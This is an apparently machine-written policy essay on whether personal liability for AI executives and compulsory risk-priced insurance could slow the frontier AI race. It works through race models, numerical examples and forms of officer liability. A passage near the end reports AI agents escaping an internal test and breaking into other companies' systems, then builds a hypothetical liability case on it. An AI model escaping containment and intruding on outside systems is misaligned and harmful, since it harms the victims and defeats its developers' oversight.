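# Personal liability for executives and risk-scaled insurance as ways to slow the race in frontier AI development

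## The two proposals and the terms they rest on

Personal liability for executives and risk-scaled insurance are two legal measures that could slow the competition among the companies building the most capable AI systems. Lawmakers often define these companies, called frontier developers, as those that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Competition to be first can produce race dynamics, in which each company takes more risk than it would alone because slowing down would give a rival the lead. In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a report on the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others, so some people want the law to slow all of them at once.

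Personal liability means a legal sanction on an individual executive: damages, a fine, a ban from office or prison. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, the entrepreneur Tsetis (2026) argues that penalties on large AI companies are "just another line item". Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, would punish only leaders who release systems they know to pose serious risks, ignore their safety teams or hide problems from regulators.

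The second proposal is a law requiring every frontier developer to hold insurance against the harm its models might do. Insurers would set each company's premium according to its measured risk, and could refuse to cover a company that failed an inspection. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes both pricing and refusal of cover as sources of pressure on developers.

The measures are paired because personal liability affects the person who decides, while insurance affects the company's running costs. Suppose a chief executive must choose between releasing a model in March and testing it until June. With personal liability, the executive faces a small chance of a very bad outcome, perhaps years away. With insurance, the company pays a premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong, and the premium is higher if the model is released in March. A rich company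 may pay the premium and release anyway, and an executive who never expects to end up in court may ignore the threat of liability, so each measure might work where the other is weak.

No one has yet adopted the two proposals together as a standard platform. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It defines "developer" broadly enough to include people with day-to-day managerial authority, but it has no insurance requirement. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, start with insurance and propose a mutual insurer that the frontier companies would own jointly.

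### Liability

Courts have two basic rules for deciding who pays after an accident, both defined in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008). Under negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian while riding at night without lights, for example, has to pay. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays however careful they were. A demolition firm whose blast cracks a neighbour's wall pays for the wall even if it took every known precaution.

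The rule that would apply to AI is unsettled. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls that burden impossible because a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and safety choices. This seems too strong. Anat Lior, also a law professor, points out in the Axios piece that a court can infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light without examining its software. But the rule against running a red light is clear, and no comparably clear standard exists yet for how much testing a frontier model needs.

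Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners and managers do not owe its debts. If a bakery company fails owing $200,000, a shareholder who put in $10,000 loses the $10,000 but keeps their house. The rule encourages people to invest, but it also means that the people who gain most from a gamble do not bear all of the loss.

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. An example, with figures from Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986), is a van owner who has $30,000 and causes a $100,000 injury. Being judgment-proof weakens the owner's incentive to take care. To illustrate with invented figures, if the chance of an accident is 10 percent a year and better brakes costing $4,000 a year would cut it to 5 percent, the brakes would prevent $5,000 of expected harm (5 percent of $100,000) and are worth buying. But the owner can lose only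 $30,000, so the brakes would save them only $1,500 in expected damages, and they do not buy them. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm, the best choice for society minimises x + p(x)h, while an owner with assets w, smaller than h, minimises roughly x + p(x)w.

The same owner has little reason to insure voluntarily. At a 10 percent risk, full cover costs about $10,000 a year before the insurer's expenses, and *The judgment proof problem* shows that seven-tenths of this covers the $70,000 that the owner would never have had to pay. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

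Frontier developers are much richer than van owners, so the problem arises only when the harm is much larger. Several bills define catastrophic harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one cause, and a large technology company could survive a judgment of that size. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills one million people. Even at $1 million per death, damages would come to $1 trillion, which the essay argues would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Both measures could only work against such harms by preventing them, because victims could not collect the damages afterwards.

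### Insurance

A homeowner's policy illustrates the insurance terms used here. The premium is the price of cover, say $1,200 a year. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears. With a $1,000 deductible, the owner pays $1,000 of the damage from a $9,000 kitchen fire and the insurer pays $8,000. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, so an owner with a $300,000 limit whose house costs $400,000 to rebuild is left $100,000 short. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy does not cover. If the policy excludes floods, the owner gets nothing when a flood ruins the ground floor. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, an owner might put off replacing old wiring because the insurer would pay for a fire.

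AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that a unit of the company Verisk has published forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The unit writes the standard policy wording that most US commercial insurers use. If insurers adopt the forms widely, a company may hold a liability policy and still have no cover for what its models do.

Moral hazard is the main theoretical objection to using insurance as a brake. Insurance takes risk away from the company, and a company with less at stake should, other things equal, be less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this and adds that the effect grows with the policy limit. Insurers have ways to push back. A deductible leaves the company with some of the loss. An individually priced premium rewards precautions, and the insurer can monitor the company, make cover conditional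 on certain practices, or refuse a claim after gross negligence. If this pressure outweighs the moral hazard, the result is what Trout calls a net regulatory effect: less harm with insurance than without it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though it did not fund the paper.)

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that an insurance requirement tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is, and to weaken it when they cannot. A home insurer can send someone to inspect the wiring, but an equivalent check for a frontier model is much harder to specify.

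Insurance also depends on liability. The lawyers Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing against the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays what the policyholder owes. If no court will hold the policyholder responsible, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge more for a dangerous model than for a safe one.

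### Care and activity level

"Slowing down" can mean doing each thing more safely, which economists call care, or doing less of it, which they call activity level. In Trout's illustration, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity level is how many miles they drive. A frontier developer's care includes testing a model before release, securing it, and monitoring it after release. Its activity level is the number and size of its training runs and how often it releases models.

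Shavell argued in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* that negligence controls activity level poorly. A careful driver owes nothing for accidents, so the driver keeps adding trips until one more has no value to them, even though each trip still puts other people at some risk. It would be better for society if the driver stopped when the value of the last trip equalled its expected harm. For example, a haulier has four possible trips this week, which would earn $200, $120, $60 and $20, and each causes an expected $40 of accident losses even with perfect driving. A careful haulier makes all four trips under negligence, but skips the $20 trip under strict liability because each trip then costs an average of $40 in damages.

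A negligence rule might therefore leave an AI developer free to train and release as often as it liked, provided that it took reasonable precautions with each release. Those precautions would still slow releases somewhat, because thorough testing takes months. But anyone who wants fewer training runs, as well as better-tested ones, has a reason to prefer strict liability. Insurance premiums raise the same issue. A premium that rises with each training run discourages further runs, while a flat annual fee does not. Penalizing an executive for signing a false safety certificate affects only how much care the developer takes.

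Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, observe that judgment-proof firms, which lack the wealth to pay for a major accident, are unlikely to choose the right level of care or the right scale of operation.

Insurance could even raise the activity level. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists faster adoption among the benefits of a well-functioning insurance market, because more firms are willing to use a technology that is safer, cheaper and better understood. Those firms are mostly users of AI, not developers, but more customers mean more revenue from the next model, which gives developers less reason to delay it. Whether compulsory insurance slows development therefore depends on how much it costs developers compared with the revenue it brings them.

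### Advocates and doubters

People who otherwise agree on little support liability for AI harms. Arnold's statement to the US Senate, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), urged strict liability for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and limits on developers' power to pass liability to others by contract. The economist Baker wants managers to face prosecution and jail (*Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill for civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack other systems (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks also favour holding developers financially responsible, but under existing law and instead of new rules, according to Eastland (*Trump's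 AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are among the doubters, and Trout draws on their work for cases of insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. A 2024 article in the legal publication Lawfare describes lawsuits as important but secondary, and regulation by a public agency as probably the better choice if only one were possible. Part of the industry wants less liability. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

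### The chain of premises

The case for using these measures to slow the race needs five things to be true:

1. Competition makes frontier developers take excess risk.
2. A cost tied to risk would change what they choose.
3. The cost can reach the people who decide.
4. Someone can set the cost roughly right.
5. The cost can bind the rivals who matter.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent and each can be partly true. For example, an insurance premium that is half of what it should be may still delay a release. The measures could also do good without slowing any developer, for instance by compensating victims.

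On the first premise, Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), attributes underinvestment in safety to the race, to the slow pace of regulation and to judgment-proofness, meaning that a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A company that neglects safety because it could never pay for a catastrophe would do so even without rivals, so insurance might help there even if the race is exaggerated. But the think tank CNAS (2024) warns that one company's irresponsible practices may have "a contagion effect" on its competitors' incentives. The second premise depends on how large the prize is for being first. If it is large enough, a developer will pay almost any premium and carry on.

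The third premise can fail because of ordinary corporate arrangements. Companies often indemnify their executives, which means paying their legal costs, damages or fines. They also buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to cover claims against those executives. A developer can buy its compulsory cover from a captive insurer, an insurance company that it owns, so the premium stays within the corporate group.

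The closest warning for the fourth comes from insurance against hacking. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, companies kept most incidents quiet, and insurers struggled to work out how often attacks happened and what they cost. The problem is worse for frontier AI catastrophes, which have no record of past losses. Sanctions on executives also need calibrating, because a trivial fine changes nothing, while the threat of prison for honest mistakes could drive careful people out of the job and leave it to the reckless.

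The fifth premise depends partly on where developers are located. Claims Journal (2026) reported that when a strong new Chinese model appeared in July 2026, Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models. An American statute can reach a foreign developer that does business or holds assets in the United States, but has much less power over one that does neither. A domestic law could slow American companies together if they are mostly racing one another, but might slow only one side if they are mostly racing a laboratory in China.

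## Why competing developers hurry, and what liability could change

Frontier developers might hurry even without rivals, because they want revenue soon or doubt that their models are dangerous. But if competition is the main cause, liability could slow developers down by making each of them lose more than it gains by hurrying.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between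 teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win the race, but its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Here µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety.

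Knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If the two teams in this example know their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But extra teams lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

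The model doesn't include liability, but a penalty is easy to add. Suppose the winner pays a penalty L, measured as a multiple of the prize, if its AI causes a disaster. For teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the same calculation gives a safety level of (L + µ(1 + L)/n) / (e + L), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and µ and e equal to 1, a penalty of half the prize raises safety from 50 to 83 percent, and a penalty equal to the prize raises it to 100 percent. The penalty both makes a disaster worse for the winner and makes winning with an unsafe system less attractive.

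### Two developers and a $100 billion prize

An example with invented figures shows how large the penalty might have to be. Two developers compete for a $100 billion prize, and each can be careful or fast. Each wins half the time if they make the same choice, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. A careful developer's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast developer's system has a 5 percent chance. A catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm to outsiders.

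Without liability, going fast raises a developer's expected winnings from $50 billion to $80 billion if its rival is careful, and from $20 billion to $50 billion if its rival is fast. The gain is $30 billion whatever the rival does, so both go fast. Each still expects to win $50 billion, the same as if both had been careful, but total expected harm rises from $20 billion to $100 billion (adding the two risks and ignoring the small chance that both systems fail).

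Now suppose each developer must pay for all the harm its system causes. Expected damages are $10 billion for a careful developer and $50 billion for a fast one. Moving fast therefore adds $40 billion in expected damages but gains only $30 billion, so both developers slow down. The table gives one developer's expected profit after damages, in billions of dollars.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | No liability | Victims can collect up to $500 billion | Victims can collect all $1,000 billion |
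|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Fast | Careful | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| Careful | Fast | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 25 | 0 |

If victims can collect only $500 billion, because the developer has no more, speed adds an average of $20 billion in damages and both developers still race. Each pays an average of $25 billion in damages but makes the same choice it would make without liability. The break-even point is $750 billion, where the 4 percent extra risk adds an average of $30 billion in damages, equal to the gain from speed. To deter racing, the amount victims can collect must exceed the gain from speed divided by the extra risk that speed creates.

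This result is all-or-nothing because each developer is given only two choices. A real developer can test for one more week or one more month, so a smaller liability would probably lead to a shorter delay, as it does in the extended Armstrong model.

The example also assumes that speed adds nothing to the total prize, which favors the case for slowing down. In practice, earlier products bring earlier revenue and real benefits. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slowdown, that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Ya Libnan reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide after the heads of several laboratories called for a slowdown, which suggests that investors think one would be expensive. If speed enlarges the prize, developers gain more by hurrying, and the liability needed to stop them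 from hurrying is larger.

### When a catastrophe hurts both rivals

In the example, only outsiders suffer, but a large enough catastrophe would hurt the developers too. Results from recent models differ on whether this risk would restrain developers without legal intervention.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, wins a prize V. Otherwise a catastrophe causes each player a loss of D, including the one that held back. Because both players bear D, it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.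 Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

With invented figures of $10 billion for I, 90 percent for π and $1,000 billion for D, players deploy once AGI is worth $11 billion, even though deploying carries an expected loss until AGI is worth $122 billion. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth $233 billion. A liability that falls only on whoever deploys does not cancel out, so a liability of $500 billion would raise the players' threshold from $11 billion to $67 billion, and one of 2D, or $2,000 billion, would raise it to the planner's $233 billion. Tan accepts that no one could put up 2D for a global catastrophe, but notes that any smaller amount still helps.

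Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose their speed continuously and can see each other's progress, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The model does not include liability, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore any of society's losses.

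The two models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's, the rival deploys anyway and the danger stays the same, so holding back only gives the rival the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses reduces the danger to itself, and its rival may pause too. I find Fudenberg and Koh's model more realistic for ordinary AI releases, where developers can watch one another and respond, and Tan's more realistic for a final sprint that each side thinks will decide the race.

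Suppose, in the two-developer example, that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Under full liability, a developer then does better by being careful if its rival is careful ($45 billion against $40 billion), but by being fast if its rival is fast ($25 billion against $18 billion). Liability would make mutual caution possible without guaranteeing it, and the developers would still need some reason to trust each other to be careful.

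The effect of knowing a rival's progress also depends on whether developers can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hidden progress makes restraint easier, because teams choose only once and cannot punish a rival that abandons restraint. Insurers' inspections could reveal how far each developer has got, which would be more likely to calm a continuing race than one near its end.

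### The prize and the danger as separate causes

In the two-developer example, full liability makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders but not for the winnings it takes from its rival. If the prize were above about $133 billion, moving faster would gain a developer more than $40 billion, and both would race even though they paid for all the harm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much two causes contribute to developers' hurry. Laboratories are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability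 of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the relative differences are more informative than the absolute figures.

Liability could close much of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, even with the prize intact, by making each laboratory count the danger it imposes on the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap, but the contest's share averaged over both orders of removal is 65 percent. By subtraction, removing the hazard externality first must close more than 60 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the same subtraction gives about 81 percent.

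However, in Gan's scenario a catastrophe wipes out every laboratory's stake, so a bill that arrived afterwards would deter no one. Laboratories would have to pay earlier, for example through an insurance premium or a deposit they could forfeit.

Gan's figures also suggest that more safety research cannot replace slower development. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

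### When the law binds only one side

Suppose a law applies to only one of the two developers. That developer is careful while its rival is fast, and expected harm falls from $100 billion to $60 billion. But the rival now wins 80 percent of the time. A government that also cares who wins may not want this trade.

The fall in harm also depends on the loser's system being dangerous. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, expected harm is $50 billion when both developers are fast. Binding one of them reduces it only to $42 billion, because the unbound developer now usually wins. In this version of the example, binding one developer increases expected harm if the unbound rival's risk is above about 7.7 percent. Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

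China is the rival that American politicians worry about most. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown by American companies would help their Chinese competitors. How much it would help depends on the size of the American lead. The 80 percent figure is for two developers that start level, whereas a developer with a long lead could take more care and still usually win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may build a lead of a chosen size and then pause until its rival or safety knowledge catches up. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer.

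China might also slow down for its own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and argues that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium. The outcome depends on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. An American liability law would not directly change China's calculation, but it might make an American offer to slow down more believable.

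Developers could also move abroad. Under full liability, a careful developer with a careful rival expects a profit of $40 billion. If it moved, escaped liability and went fast, it would win 80 percent of the time, for an expected profit of $80 billion. A law that applied only to companies based in the country would therefore push developers out. If the law instead applied to anyone selling there, a developer that moved to escape it would have to give up the country's customers, and moving would pay only if those customers accounted for less than half of the prize. The United States might be a large enough market to keep developers from leaving, but a small country would not be.

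Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall them, the people who modify them may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages, and a foreign developer may be beyond the reach of American courts. Heavy liability for American developers could also lead users to switch to foreign open-weight models.

Openness could also weaken the race. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals. Releasing a model's parameters is a smaller step toward openness than publishing the research behind it.

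### Very large prizes, extinction and distrust

Anthropic has told investors that it sees a potential market of $30 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes this figure as a boast. It is an estimate of possible revenue for the whole industry, and no company will collect all of it. But even a prize of $1 trillion would raise the gain from speed in the two-developer example to $300 billion, and the break-even liability would then be $7.5 trillion, more than seven times the harm. Trout goes further and argues that we should take the leaders of these companies to believe that whoever wins the race decides humanity's future. If they do believe this, no damages award could outweigh the prize.

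Few decisions determine who wins the race. A company that delays a release from March to June risks losing some customers and revenue, but it can usually catch up. Liability could affect many decisions like this, even if it would fail to deter a company whose next release would settle the race.

Liability is harder to apply to extinction because no court would survive to award damages. Tan proposes that developers commit a large sum before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Sanctions on executives could also apply when a developer deploys without a certificate. Penalties could then take effect before a catastrophe, but the certificate would have to be reliable, and no one yet knows how to certify that a very capable system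 is safe.

Ordinary liability could also reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Tan and Trout both expect precautions against survivable disasters to lower that risk, because the same failures could cause either kind of disaster. This is plausible when the failure is a model escaping its developer's control, but less plausible for precautions that work only because people can notice a failure and repair the damage.

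Some leaders may race because they think a rival would do worse. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and puts it at D(π_self − π_rival), which is the cost of a catastrophe (D) multiplied by how much safer the leader thinks their own company is than the rival. If D is $1,000 billion and a leader thinks their own company has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the rival has 90 percent, the premium is $50 billion. Cancelling it would take a liability of $1,000 billion, because the leader sees only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and having to pay. The premium grows with D, so the people who most fear AI can have the strongest incentive to build it first.

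Amodei argues similarly in his essay that refusing to build the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given a more fatalistic reason. In a remark quoted in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), he recalled dragging his feet on AI and then deciding that "it's happening whether I do it or not". For leaders like these, a law may do more by making rivals safer than by threatening damages. If both companies had to pass the same credible inspection, each would have less reason to fear the other's success.

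### Whether developers could pay

The $750 billion break-even figure raises the question of how much victims could collect. Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, with assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It was less certain that the start-ups could. Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion and had revenue of about $2 billion a year. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and might have had to ask its investors for the money.

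Trout concludes, contrary to Trout's earlier work, that judgment-proofness (a company's inability to pay all the damages it could owe) is not the main distortion in the industry. To support this, Trout imagines requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident, and guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently.

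The two-developer example supports this. Collectible liability of $20 billion adds only $0.8 billion to the expected cost of speed, and $80 billion adds $3.2 billion, compared with a gain of $30 billion. But Trout considers only losses small enough to insure. By the same arithmetic, for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the gap between what a developer owes and what it can pay could decide whether it races. Friedman notes that one estimate of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States is $16 trillion.

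Anthropic's finances have improved since Trout wrote. By September 2026 it had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf. A company that investors valued at $1 trillion could, on paper, pay the $750 billion.

A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and those profits could vanish if one of its models caused a catastrophe. Customers might leave, and governments might shut its systems down. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 90 percent of its value, only $100 billion would remain.

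Friedman proposes making the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Suppose that each developer in the example can pay $500 billion and must cover the other's shortfall. Neither has a new reason to slow down alone, because going fast still adds only $20 billion to its own bill. But each now pays when its rival is reckless. If both race, each expects to make nothing, compared with $25 billion without the sharing rule. If both are careful, each expects $40 billion, compared with $45 billion without it. The rule therefore doubles what each gains from an agreement to slow down, from $20 billion to $40 billion, and gives each a reason to check that the other keeps to it. Such an agreement might need an exemption from competition law, which Friedman suggests writing into the statute.

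If developers can pay for the harm they cause and still take too much risk, something else must explain it. Trout points to the race for market share and to start-ups that lose money and need fast growth to keep their investors. For these companies, falling behind is a more immediate threat than a rare catastrophe. Competition encourages safety work that wins customers, such as stopping models from inventing facts. It gives companies less reason to work on preventing a disaster that may never happen, because that wins few customers and rivals can copy much of the research. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This fits the theory, but researchers might say the same about an industry with no race.

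### What laboratory heads said in September 2026

Better evidence comes from the people making the decisions. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks more acute. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to pace development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering a slowdown.

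Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but ABC News reported that their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and to some extent on government. One would expect this from people who see a collective problem. They did take some steps alone. Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI delayed a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards. So competition did not rule out all restraint, at least when the restraint was minor or brief.

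AI company leaders may be calling for a slowdown out of self-interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. The leaders may be sincere as well, so I treat their statements as moderate evidence of a collective problem and weak evidence about which remedy they would accept.

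Afterwards, on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a modest agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and finds that it would not slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

The law could enforce promises that developers make voluntarily. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the AI race, developers that skip safety may lose a round's earnings if someone discovers it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this line of work, reports that sanctioning every unsafe developer also suppresses useful innovation when the risk is worth taking. It reports that sanctioning only those that have made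 a voluntary commitment avoids this problem and still greatly reduces unsafe behaviour. However, developers can avoid these sanctions by refusing to make the commitment.

Developers have a financial reason to prefer a shared speed limit to liability. In the two-developer example, each expects $50 billion under a speed limit, the same as in the race, but only $40 billion under full liability. Both measures produce the same caution, but under liability the developers also pay for the remaining risk.

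## The forms that executives' personal liability takes

When a court orders a company to pay damages, its shareholders bear the loss. An executive pays only if another rule makes them personally liable. Several such rules exist, though none was written for AI. They differ in what triggers them, what state of mind they require, whom they cover and what sanction they impose.

| Form | Trigger | State of mind | Who can be liable | Sanction |
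|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a wrong | A crime or civil wrong | Whatever that wrong requires | Anyone who did, ordered or approved it | Damages, fine or prison |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | The company's breach of certain public welfare laws | None | Anyone with authority to prevent or correct the breach | Usually a fine or a short prison term |
| False certification (US) | Signing an untrue statement about a financial report | Knowledge that it is untrue | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
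| Duty of responsibility (Britain) | A financial firm's breach of a regulatory requirement | None, but the manager must have failed to take reasonable steps | The senior manager in charge of that activity | Fine or public censure |
| Duty of oversight (Delaware) | Having no reporting system, or ignoring its warnings | Bad faith | Directors and officers | Damages paid to the company |
| Ban from office (US) | Securities fraud | Intent or recklessness | Anyone who committed the fraud | Loss of the right to run a public company |
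| Recovery of pay (US) | Misconduct that forces a company to correct its accounts | None on the executive's part | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Repayment of bonuses and share profits |

Some of these sanctions are harm-based, meaning they apply only after harm has occurred. Others are conduct-based and apply to a forbidden act or omission, such as signing a false certificate, whether or not harm follows.

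A hard hypothetical case shows how much the forms of liability differ. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company, and that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents. In the hypothetical case, a similar break-in happens at a laboratory whose chief executive has moved up a release date to beat a rival. The head of safety warns the head of research that the test environment may not contain the agents, but the head of research runs the test anyway. The chief executive never hears of the warning.

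### Why most intent-based crimes would reach no one

The break-in most resembles hacking. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. The model got in, but it is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The engineers who started the test did not intend an attack. The head of research knew of a risk, but taking it was reckless at most, and the law requires an intention to get in. The head of safety tried to prevent the break-in, and the chief executive knew nothing about it.

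Courts sometimes treat a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but the chief executive in this case suspected nothing.

The company would probably escape conviction too. In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. In England, the crime must be committed by a senior manager acting within their authority. Slabe points out that both rules require a person with a guilty mind. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew, but that would not supply the missing intent here, because nobody at this laboratory intended a break-in.

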